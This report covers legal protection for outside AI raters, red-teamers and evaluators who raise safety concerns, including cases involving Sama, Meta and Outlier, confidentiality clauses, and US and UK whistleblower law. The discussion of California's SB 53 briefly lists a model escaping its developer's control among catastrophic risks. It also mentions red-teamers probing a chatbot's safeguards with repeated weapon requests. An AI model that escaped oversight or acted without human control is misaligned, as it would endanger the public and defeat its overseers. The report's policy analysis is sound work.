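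None of the four cases led to a known official inquiry into what the rater or tester had reported. The labor board could restore the raters' jobs, but assessing Bard's safety was not its task. The authorities that looked into Grok were responding to images that anyone on X could see, and they would have no such public evidence if someone warned them about an unreleased model.

Labenz would probably have had no case before the labor board, because he was an unpaid volunteer rather than an employee and was acting alone. But he got closer to the people in charge than any of the raters did. Stackhouse, who could invoke labor law, had no way to reach anyone at Google responsible for Bard's safety.

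### The cases that never become public

Four cases are too few to estimate how often companies retaliate, and they are not a random sample. Outsiders mostly learn about people who went to the press or filed a complaint, and people have more reason to do so when raising a concern privately has failed. The sample would still be too small and unrepresentative if it included the Sama annotators in Kenya who described footage from Meta's smart glasses, or Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who took his concerns about an image generator to a US regulator.

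Suppose 100 outside workers raise a concern and 90 get a satisfactory answer in private. The other ten go public, and five of them lose their work. Half of the known cases then involve a loss of work, although only 5% of the people who raised a concern suffered one. If 70 of the 90 had instead lost their work and kept quiet about it, the true share would be 75%, but the known cases would look the same.

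Neither calculation includes people who notice a problem and never mention it. Labenz was nearly one of them, since he waited a year before telling the full story. Most of the contractors who spoke to Alba did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The known cases may also make raters and testers look more accurate than they are, because mistaken concerns are less likely to become news.

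Alba also describes an internal complaint at Accenture, another Google vendor. Accenture had workers in the United States writing creative answers for Bard, and briefly moved them to reviewing obscene and graphic prompts. After one of them complained to Accenture's human resources department, the project ended abruptly for the US team. Some of their counterparts in Manila continued to work on Bard.

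## How can a company retaliate against someone it does not employ?

A company can often hurt an outsider as badly as it could an employee just by letting her contract lapse or sending her no more tasks. To punish an employee, it usually has to dismiss, demote or discipline her, and in many countries she can demand a reason. Companies routinely let contracts lapse and stop sending tasks for ordinary business reasons, so an outsider who loses work after raising a concern may never find out why.

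### Work that stops coming

The least visible way to retaliate is to not renew a worker's contract. Whichever company hired the worker, the developer or the vendor, makes that decision, and the only record of it may be an end date that was in the contract from the start. Ed Stackhouse could challenge Appen's decision to dismiss him, but a freelancer whose three-month contract runs out would first have to show that the company would have renewed it if she had not raised concerns. A written promise of more work would help, as would evidence that the company kept colleagues with similar results.

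A worker can also keep her account but find her task queue empty. The empty queue looks the same to her whether a project manager took her off the project, software ranked her below other workers, or the client ran out of data. Empty queues are common. In the US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of data workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. She could ask others on the project whether they still have work, but if they do, the platform could reply that they have different skills.

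Deactivation leaves a clearer trace, because the worker can no longer log in and may get a message naming the rule she broke. The platform decides whether to deactivate an account, and may have reserved the right to do so without a reason. Outlier's terms let it close an account "immediately without prior notice for any reason", according to Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, which summarizes reporting by the news site Rest of World. The terms also let Outlier withhold some or all of a worker's pay if it finds a violation. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* list removal from tasks as another penalty.

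Losing an account can cost a worker most of her income. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* reports on a study of 35 European workers on the Outlier platform by the French research group DiPLab and the technical team Reversing.Works. Many of the workers earned 70 to 100% of their income there. But an unexplained suspension is weak evidence of retaliation. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker whom Outlier suspended over an alleged policy breach while he was waiting to be paid. He got no proper reply, and nothing suggests that he had reported a safety problem.

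Evidence of retaliation can be much stronger for a group than for one person. Suppose a platform deactivates 5% of its workers every month for ordinary reasons, and 20 workers complain about a model. On average, one of the 20 would lose her account within a month anyway. If four do, chance is a poor explanation, because four or more would lose their accounts by chance only about 1.6% of the time. But none of the four can tell whether she would have lost her account anyway. The platform also holds the figures, and an individual worker knows neither the usual deactivation rate nor who else complained.

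### Sama and the footage from Meta's glasses

A client can also end a vendor's whole contract, which takes the work away from everyone on the project, including people who never complained. The vendor sends the notices, and the client's reasons may appear only in correspondence that the workers do not see. Meta ended a large contract with the outsourcing firm Sama in 2026, though it is disputed whether this was retaliation.

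On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa. Sama's annotators in Nairobi were labeling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train the glasses' AI. They told the reporters they had seen bank details and people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. One worker thought the people in the videos did not know they were recording, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that the annotators had no way to flag footage they believed was recorded without consent. If so, they had no obvious internal channel to try before going to the press.

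The worker whom Arends calls Grace said that Meta cleared all the queues around midnight on the day the report came out, which stopped the work. A search for the sources followed. She recalled hearing, "If we find you, we are going to deal with you," but it is unclear from her account whether the threat came from Sama or Meta. LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek article based on the Guardian's reporting, says that Meta paused its work with Sama in the month before the layoffs. This broadly supports Grace's account of the pause but does not confirm its exact timing.

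On 16 April Sama announced that it would make 1,108 people redundant because Meta had given notice to end a "major engagement" in Nairobi. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan organization that campaigns for accountability in technology, said the workers got six days' notice. Grace, who had worked for Sama for more than a decade, said she and her colleagues had heard that the Swedish report was the reason.

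Meta said instead that it had ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, but it did not specify which ones. It also said that users' photos and videos are private and that people review them only with the user's consent, to improve the product. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failing. It had tried to talk to Meta to save the jobs, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). Sama also said it was following Kenya's redundancy law and offering counseling to the laid-off workers.

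Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against the workers who had spoken out. He said Meta was enforcing "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to the allegation. Wambalo is suing Meta over his earlier work as a content moderator, so he has a stake in the dispute.

If Grace is right about the queues, the Swedish report almost certainly triggered the pause, since Meta could hardly have finished reviewing Sama's standards by midnight. But the pause also stopped annotators from seeing users' private footage, which Meta had good reason to do even without any ill will toward the workers.

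Meta's motive for ending the contract seven weeks later is harder to establish, because by then it had several reasons to leave. Former moderators had been suing Sama and Meta since 2022, and the sociologist Antonio Casilli told PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* that Sama had already become a "poisoned" partner. The UK's privacy regulator had written to Meta in early March, and Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation into the glasses on 31 March. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) suggests the Kenyan investigation may have led Meta to distance itself from Nairobi. The Swedish report very probably contributed to the decision, since it set off the regulators' inquiries. There is no public evidence that Meta meant to punish anyone.

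Casilli also noted that the workers breached their confidentiality clauses by giving their accounts. Meta's unspecified "standards" may have included keeping such information secret, in which case enforcing the contract would have meant punishing the disclosure.

Kenyan redundancy law does not resolve this, because it concerns the employer's reasons. In June 2026 a Kenyan court ruled that employers must prove a job has become unnecessary before making someone redundant, according to Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026). Sama could probably prove that easily for the glasses project, since its client had left. But the alleged retaliation was by Meta, which says it was not the employer. EU whistleblower law, by contrast, forbids ending a supply contract early as a reprisal.

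Ending a whole contract can also turn colleagues against whoever spoke up, and future sources may fear their anger as much as the client's. A worker told PressAfrik that some people at Sama blamed more than 1,000 job losses on those who had talked to the press. She said that anyone there who reported a problem could quickly become a target.

In November 2026 Sama told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Anyone with a claim against Sama may now have to compete with its other creditors, so it matters more whether Kenyan courts will hold Meta responsible. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab has since called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

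### The moderators' lawsuits and the blacklisting claim

Two older cases are testing Meta's responsibility for content moderators who worked on Facebook for Sama between 2019 and 2023. Their outcome could also matter to people who train AI models for a foreign client. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued in 2022. He says that working conditions were poor and that Sama paid him irregularly and dismissed him for trying to form a union.

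A larger group, reported at between 183 and 187 people, sued in March 2023 after Sama stopped moderating for Facebook and dismissed them. They allege that when Facebook moved the work to another vendor, Majorel, they were blacklisted from the same jobs there, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The same month, a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals and barred Meta and Majorel from blacklisting the moderators. Such an order protects workers while a case runs and is not a finding that they were blacklisted.

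A blacklist is hard to prove because it may never be written down. The client could mention a few names to the new vendor, or a recruiter could reject everyone who had worked for the old vendor. Rejected applicants are rarely told why. Unlike a lone applicant, the moderators can compare how many of them applied with how many Majorel hired. A high rejection rate among experienced people would be suspicious, but a message from Meta or an instruction to recruiters would be much better evidence. The moderators would probably need a court's help to get either.

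Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no operations there and did not employ the moderators directly. The labor court rejected this argument in April 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024. But the appeal judges overturned an order that had suspended the dismissals and kept the moderators on salary. The moderators could therefore continue their case against Meta, but without pay. Meanwhile, according to Cook's summary, Meta had moved the work to West Africa.

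Neither case had produced a known judgment on the merits by November 2026. allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reports that the court postponed rulings due on 12 February. The court has since ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination on her written statement. This order is a procedural step, although allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presents it as a ruling in the moderators' favor. The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama has defended its record, saying it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support.

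In a separate suit, 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings. One of them, code-named MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating workers and dismissing anyone who did not comply, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

### How monitoring can identify a source

Workers could avoid most of these risks by reporting anonymously, but the systems that assign and record their work make anonymity difficult. A company with good logs can use the details that make a safety report useful, such as the prompt and the date, to find out who saw the model's answer.

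If a project has 1,000 raters and sends each item to five of them at random, a report about one answer narrows the search to five people. If the report describes two answers, there is about a 98% chance that only the source rated both, which would identify her even if she didn't give her name. At Sama, one annotator described a video in which a man left his glasses on a bedside table and his wife later came in and changed her clothes. Meta or Sama could have looked up who had opened that clip, though there is no evidence that either did.

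The privacy group noyb filed five complaints about worker monitoring at Outlier on 27 October 2026, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow workers on the platform and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video replay of a whole work session. Workers must also submit identity documents and videos of their faces, and noyb says the platform repeats these checks without explanation.

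On some projects, Outlier also applies separate screen-monitoring terms, published in August 2026. Volny's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* reports that the monitoring tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and may capture private messages or other open programs. If a worker messages a journalist while the tool is running, the screenshots could become evidence against her.

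Scale AI, which runs Outlier, called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it disclosed its practices to workers and required their consent. It says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. It also says workers opt into the screen-recording tool and switch it on themselves.

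AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in Outlier accounts, so the fraud concern is real. But Scale's other stated purpose, protecting confidential information, could easily include finding out who leaked it. Consent also means less if workers have to give it to get tasks. The regulators have yet to decide whether the monitoring is lawful, and noyb has not publicly alleged that Scale used the monitoring to find a whistleblower.

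The same records could help a worker prove retaliation by showing, for example, that someone had flagged her account or that her tasks stopped the day after she complained. EU law gives people a right to copies of their personal data, but noyb says that four workers who asked Outlier for theirs between December 2025 and May 2026 got no answer. noyb has also asked the regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, which could reveal why some workers' task queues go empty.

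### Testers who lose access to a model

A developer can punish a tester by closing her account or ending her early access to a model. The developer makes this decision alone, and the only evidence is usually a failed login or a short message citing its terms of use. Retaliation is hard to prove because testing for dangerous behavior often looks like misuse. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a bomb recipe a hundred times, to find out when its safeguards fail, may trigger the same automatic ban as someone who wants the recipe.

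A ban is more likely to be enforcement than retaliation if it follows the prompts, before the developer knows of any findings, and if the developer restores the account once the researcher explains. A ban that comes only after she publishes is more suspicious, particularly if other people who sent similar prompts keep their accounts. Nathan Labenz's removal from OpenAI's red team fits neither description well because, as he describes it, OpenAI was enforcing confidentiality against someone who was also raising a concern.

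The film artist Reid Southen had a stronger case for suspecting punishment. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of film scenes. They wrote in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and again after he reported more from a new account. Midjourney then added a rule threatening to ban users who try to infringe copyright. The first ban came before that rule, so it must have had some other basis, which may have been an older rule.

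A company's stated legal reason can also turn out to be weak. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using a browser extension to collect data on political advertising. Facebook said they were gathering data without permission and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook did have a rule against automated data collection, but the researchers could show that the company had chosen to apply it to them.

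Few testers have a regulator who can correct the company's explanation. An organization that needs access to the next model may not want to dispute losing access to this one. Outside researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed in 2024 that developers promise not to suspend accounts or sue over good-faith safety research. They also wanted someone independent of the developer to help decide who qualifies, because a developer deciding alone could still exclude its critics.

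## What do confidentiality agreements forbid, and what must they allow?

Most confidentiality agreements in AI data work forbid raters to tell anyone outside the project what they have seen. In the United States, federal law overrides such agreements mainly when someone reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or discusses it with a lawyer. A rater who thinks a model is dangerous, but has no reason to think anyone broke the law, has much less legal protection. British law also protects reports of dangers to health and safety, but only if the person reporting counts as a worker.

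### How secrecy passes from one contract to the next

A rater's duty of confidentiality often starts in a contract between the developer and a vendor, which the rater doesn't sign. The vendor then makes its own contract with the rater. Red-teamers and evaluators who deal directly with the developer sign an access agreement instead.

Developers rarely publish their vendor contracts, but Anthropic has a standard one on its website, the *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024). It is a general form for suppliers, but it has a clause on crowd work, so Anthropic apparently meant it for data vendors too. Everything the vendor produces for Anthropic is confidential, which would include a rater's own ratings. The vendor may share Anthropic's information only with people who need it, and it must bind them to the same duties of secrecy it has accepted. This is a flow-down clause, a term the vendor must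 repeat in its own contracts.

The vendor has good reason to be strict with its workers, because it is liable for whatever its subcontractors do and the agreement's usual cap on damages does not apply to leaks. Anthropic can also end the contract immediately over a leak, although it allows 30 days to fix many other breaches.

The vendor may disclose information if a court or another authority compels it to, but it must warn Anthropic where the law permits and cooperate if Anthropic contests the demand. The agreement has no exception for a vendor that goes to a regulator unprompted. The vendor may tell Anthropic about a dangerous answer, since the information is Anthropic's, but is not required to. It must report a security incident within 48 hours.

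The worker may never see these terms. The vendor needs Anthropic's written approval for any public statement about the agreement, and the two companies can change the standard terms for a particular project. A rater who found the standard terms online couldn't tell whether they applied to her work, or whether Anthropic was the client.

She also could not enforce it, because the agreement gives no rights to third parties. The agreement does protect workers by requiring crowd-work vendors to meet Anthropic's minimum wellbeing standards, but only Anthropic can enforce that requirement. California law governs the agreement, but under another clause this is not meant to give California rights to anyone working elsewhere. A rater in Nairobi could therefore be bound to confidentiality under a California contract without getting any Californian protection from it.

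Appen's *Terms and Conditions* (2022), its contract for customers, similarly makes the workers Appen's independent contractors and not the customer's employees. Appen labels the contract confidential, though the British government's procurement site hosts a copy.

Individual red-teamers also give up the right to talk about their work. When OpenAI announced its red-teaming network in 2023, it warned applicants that projects often came with NDAs or stayed confidential indefinitely. At evaluation organizations there are again two contracts, one between the researcher and the organization and one between the organization and the developer. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) describes researchers who test a developer's model, often under an unpaid partnership, but are employed only by their own organization. The organization can at least negotiate what it may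 publish, whereas a rater on a platform can only accept the terms or leave.

### What workers agree to

HumanSignal, an annotation software company, hires freelancers to label data for its customers. Its *Contractor Terms of Use* are unusually detailed and include a carve-out, a clause that exempts certain reports from the duty of secrecy. Toloka's (2026) terms for freelancers have a much narrower carve-out. Outlier's community guidelines have none, but its workers also accept separate terms of use, and a carve-out there would count just as much.

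| Terms | What is confidential | How long the duty lasts | Penalties | Carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanSignal, for workers | Task materials, other users' content and the worker's own output | No end date | Loss of pay for the tasks concerned, closed account, court order, indemnity | Contact with US federal, state or local agencies; notice of trade-secret immunity |
| Toloka, for workers | Anything learned through the platform that is not freely available, including the customer's identity | Five years after leaving; no end for personal data | Closed account, indemnity | Only disclosure that the law requires and an agency requests |
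| Outlier, guidelines for workers | Customers' names, instructions and all project content | No end date | Removal from tasks, disabled account | None |
| Anthropic, for vendors | Information that is marked confidential or normally would be, plus all work product | No end date | Immediate end of contract, uncapped damages, indemnity | Only legal compulsion |

HumanSignal's terms include an indemnity, under which a freelancer who breaks the terms must cover the company's losses from any resulting claim, with no upper limit. HumanSignal caps its own liability to her at what it paid her over the previous twelve months, or $1,000 if it paid her nothing.

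The terms also give the benefit of the secrecy duty to any third party that entrusted information to HumanSignal, so a developer could try to enforce the rater's promise directly. If Anthropic's form governed the same project, the rater could not rely on the developer's contract in the same way.

These terms may not be the whole agreement. According to HumanSignal's *Confidentiality and NDA Obligations*, workers may have to sign further NDAs before they start on a project. Its *Conduct & confidentiality* help page notes that many projects use non-public data from AI companies and that clients' names stay secret after a project ends. Toloka's terms also include any customer policies attached to a task. A Toloka worker who posted a client's name in a forum would probably be in breach.

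Outlier's rules make it hard even to prepare a report. Workers may not keep any log of project materials outside the platform, email the materials to themselves, share them with other contributors, or discuss a project with colleagues outside the approved channels. A worker who obeys these rules has to report inside the platform or reconstruct the prompt and the answer from memory. Under the guidelines, workers should raise concerns through "the appropriate channel" and may not make "false or frivolous reports" to support staff. The guidelines include an address for reporting security problems with the platform, but none for reporting dangerous answers from a client's model.

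Toloka asks its workers to report content they believe is illegal, using a checkbox on the task page or a feedback form. That could work for images of child abuse, but it is less suited to a chatbot's bad medical advice, which may not be illegal.

### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons for some of these rules. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from LawAI, a research institute that works on AI law, argues that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, companies could get rivals' secrets by hiring their staff. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. LawAI also warns that publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. For example, if a red-teamer reports a fault by posting a prompt that produces weapon instructions, the post may do more harm than the fault itself.

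Users also have an interest in secrecy, as the footage from Meta's glasses showed. Toloka's permanent ban on sharing personal data is easy to justify, because disclosing someone's medical history can still harm them after five years.

None of this is a strong reason to keep a rater from speaking to a regulator, who can receive trade secrets and hazardous details in confidence. The case for hiding the client's name from the workers themselves is even weaker. The risk that a rival or a hostile government that knew the name might place people on the project to corrupt the data is a weak justification, because an employee could do the same and developers do not hide their identity from employees.

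### Laws that limit secrecy clauses

Two US laws and one British law limit secrecy clauses. They differ in whom they protect, what a report must be about and how they affect the clause.

**Rule 21F-17** is part of the whistleblower program that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2011) set up after the financial crisis. Under the rule, "no person" may impede "an individual" from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement over such contact breaks the rule. The rule makes an exception for certain information from legal work for a client.

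SEC Rule 21F-17 does not mention employment, so its wording protects freelance raters, red-teamers and evaluators as well as employees, and binds vendors as well as developers. But the SEC has mostly used it to protect employees. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* examines settled cases since 2015, many of them over the agreements people sign when they leave a company. The first such case cost the engineering company KBR $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, published by the whistleblower's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto.

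But the SEC has also charged a broker-dealer and two investment advisers with impeding their clients, who were not employees. After that case, Bishop pointed out in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone. The SEC is not known to have used it against a data vendor.

A report is more likely to fall outside the rule because of its subject than because of who makes it. A chatbot's dangerous advice does not by itself breach securities law, but the rule would help a rater if, for example, the developer had misled investors about how it checks that advice.

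The **Defend Trade Secrets Act** of 2016 protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity, set out in section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), also covers disclosure in a court filing under seal. The officials must be federal, state or local, so the immunity as worded does not cover a Kenyan rater's report to Kenya's data protection commissioner.

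Like Rule 21F-17, the immunity protects any "individual". The same law requires employers to include notice of the immunity in any confidentiality contract with an employee, or to refer in the contract to a policy document on reporting. "Employee" here includes "any individual performing work as a contractor or consultant for an employer", so a platform that treats its raters as freelancers must still give them notice, though a developer that has no contract with the raters apparently does not have to.

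An employer that gives no notice can still sue, but it cannot recover legal fees or punitive damages. That is a small loss for a vendor that would typically be suing a low-paid rater, because it could expect to collect little from her anyway.

National Law Review's *NDA Alert* notes that the immunity also does not protect people who talk to the press, and that it covers only trade secrets. A record of a chatbot's bad answers might embarrass a developer without being a trade secret. The vendor could then sue for breach of contract, and the immunity does not apply to that claim. It also does not excuse someone who obtained the material unlawfully.

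Establishing that the immunity applies may also take a lawsuit. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a federal case from 2018, almost two years after the law took effect. A dismissed manager sued her employer for discrimination, and the employer countersued, partly because she had given company secrets to her lawyer. The court found that the immunity protected her.

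**Section 43J**, the British rule, is the only one of the three that makes a clause void. It is in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), the whistleblowing part of the Employment Rights Act 1996. Any provision in an agreement between a worker and "his employer" has no effect to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. This includes agreements to settle or drop a legal claim.

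Section 43J also applies to more kinds of report. The *Employment Rights Act 1996* lists danger to the health or safety of "any individual" among the failures that a protected disclosure can be about. A worker who reasonably believes that a chatbot's advice could injure its users may not have to show that anyone broke the law, but she must report the danger to a recipient the Act accepts.

The words "worker" and "employer" in section 43J exclude many outsiders. The section applies to an evaluator's contract with her own organization, but on its wording it does not cover that organization's access agreement with the developer, or a contract between a vendor and a developer. A freelancer has to show that she counts as a worker before section 43J helps her.

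Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 will void clauses that stop workers from disclosing harassment or discrimination, unless the agreement meets conditions that the government has yet to settle, according to Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026). This change does not cover concerns about a dangerous product. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* reports that it is due in 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements. EU law stops companies from using contracts to waive whistleblower rights, and US labor law limits secrecy rules that keep employees from discussing their working conditions.

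### OpenAI's exit agreements

Rule 21F-17 became an issue in the AI industry in 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a broad secrecy agreement and losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). LawAI writes that the agreements would essentially have barred them from criticizing OpenAI for life, even based on public facts. A group of current and former employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI.

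Their lawyers also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke its rules. They alleged that staff had needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, The Washington Post reported that July. Such a requirement would impede reports to the SEC even if OpenAI never sued anyone.

OpenAI had apologized soon after the exit terms became public and promised to remove them from future contracts. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked for details of the company's phone line for staff concerns and its process for releasing products. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) does not name the company, but the description fits OpenAI. The SEC is not known to have penalized OpenAI over the agreements.

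The change therefore came from publicity and pressure by employees, who had valuable shares at stake and could afford lawyers. Raters would find it harder to do the same.

### One clause and four possible recipients

Suppose a freelance rater in Texas has agreed to this clause: "You will not disclose any information obtained through your tasks to any person or organization without our written permission." She notices that a chatbot keeps recommending adult doses of medicine for small children. She also knows the developer has told investors that doctors check these answers, although she and her colleagues have no medical training.

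The clause forbids her to report to a regulator, because a regulator is an organization. If she writes to the SEC about the statement to investors, Rule 21F-17 bars the vendor from enforcing the clause against her. If she tells another US agency that the developer may have deceived customers, she is immune from a trade-secret claim, but the vendor could still sue her for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce the clause on public policy grounds. If she reports only the doses and does not suspect that anyone broke the law, neither Rule 21F-17 nor the trade-secret immunity protects her.

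Read literally, the clause even forbids her from asking a lawyer what it means. The trade-secret immunity covers a confidential conversation with a lawyer about the possible fraud, but it may not cover one about the doses alone. The vendor would rarely find out, since the lawyer has to keep the conversation secret.

The clause also forbids her from telling **an outside safety researcher**, and neither federal rule applies, because the researcher is not an official or a lawyer. She could suggest that the researcher test the public chatbot on children's medicines, without describing anything from her tasks. A strict vendor might still object that the idea came from confidential work.

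She has no more protection if she talks to a journalist than if she talks to the researcher, and a published article makes the vendor much more likely to look for the source.

Suppose the vendor adds a carve-out: "Nothing in this agreement prevents you from reporting a suspected breach of law, or a danger to anyone's health or safety, to a public authority in any country, or from taking legal advice about it. You may provide relevant documents and need not tell us." The rater can now report the doses and the statement to investors to a public authority, and she can show a lawyer the evidence. She still can't report to the researcher or the journalist. The vendor could include the researcher by naming an independent body that may receive reports and must protect users' data and hazardous details.

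HumanSignal's actual carve-out is broader than this one because workers may communicate with any US federal, state or local agency, and provide documents, without notifying the company, even if they don't suspect a breach of law. It is narrower because it does not mention foreign authorities, so a rater abroad who wants to warn her own government can't clearly rely on it. The trade secrets notice covers conversations with lawyers only when they concern suspected violations.

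A vendor that offers such a carve-out may also breach its own contract with the developer. Anthropic's form requires the vendor to impose the same secrecy terms it has accepted, and those terms have no exception for voluntary reports to an authority. The vendor could not lawfully forbid a report that the law protects, but it might be in breach for permitting other reports. A careful vendor would ask the developer to put the carve-out in both contracts.

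### Why a clause can deter without being enforceable

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce NDAs against genuine whistleblowers, but LawAI points out that an NDA can still be a powerful deterrent. A rater has to decide whether to report before any court rules on her NDA, and she may not be able to afford legal advice. Companies also risk little by drafting too broadly. Under HumanSignal's terms, for example, if part of a provision is invalid, the parties keep as much of its purpose as the law allows.

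The vendor can deter the rater from reporting even if it would lose in court. Suppose she earns $1,500 a month on the platform and is 90% sure that a judge would side with her. If she also sees a one-in-five chance that the vendor will close her account and leave her without work for six months, her expected loss from the closure is $1,800, however sure she is of the judge. HumanSignal can end a worker's access "with or without cause", so a carve-out may protect her from a claim for breach and still leave her without work.

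The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was still a bill before Congress when Gitau and colleagues analyzed it in July 2026, would stop employers from enforcing NDAs against employees and independent contractors who have made a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want it to also forbid companies from discouraging such disclosures, as Rule 21F-17 does for securities law. Otherwise a company could keep an intimidating clause in its contracts and never enforce it.

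Workers also have few chances to learn that a confidentiality clause would not be enforced. HumanSignal requires most disputes to go to private arbitration, where workers generally have to bring claims individually and rulings stay confidential. If a rater wins, people who later accept the same terms will probably never hear about it.

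## Do US and UK whistleblower laws cover people who are not employees?

Some US and UK whistleblower laws cover people who are not employees, but usually only against retaliation by the company that pays them. Every whistleblower law has a personal scope, which determines whom it protects and which companies may not punish them. A law that stops a vendor from dismissing a rater may therefore not stop a developer from dropping the vendor.

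A whistleblower can lose a case before anyone looks at the evidence if the law doesn't cover them. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

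LawAI points out that no general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. An American who reports a dangerous model has to rely on state law or on a federal law on a specific subject, such as fraud or railroad safety.

### California protects employees

Most of the leading US AI developers have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw) forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected breach of any law. The employee can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause for the suspicion but don't have to be right. An employer that retaliates may owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 on top of other remedies. The section makes an exception for company rules that protect trade secrets, which a developer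 or vendor could cite in its defense.

This section does not require the lawbreaker to be the employee's own employer. If a vendor's employee tells the state's Attorney General that a developer broke the law, the vendor therefore cannot legally dismiss her for it. She is less protected if she tells the developer, because its staff are usually neither her superiors nor her colleagues.

But a model can be dangerous without breaking any law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, partly closed this gap. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a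 safety framework and follow it. Breaching any of these duties is now illegal, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. As worded, that section includes a vendor's employees.

Under California's SB 53, only "covered employees" may report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. The law defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests this could cover most people whose work relates to safety, including information security staff, or just the few who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is right. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not defining "employee" or "employer".

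The danger has to be very large. The model must be at risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
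- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that recommends adult doses of medicine for small children could harm hundreds of them without meeting this definition. Each child would be a separate incident, and bad medical advice is not on the list.

Under SB 53, a covered employee who warns of a catastrophic risk needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but the San Francisco Public Press read the law too harshly when it reported that employees get almost no protection until harm has occurred.

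Developers above the $500 million threshold must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, but the law does not require them to open this channel to raters, freelancers or evaluators. Employees who use it get monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that an employee who reports an honest hunch may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if her name leaks.

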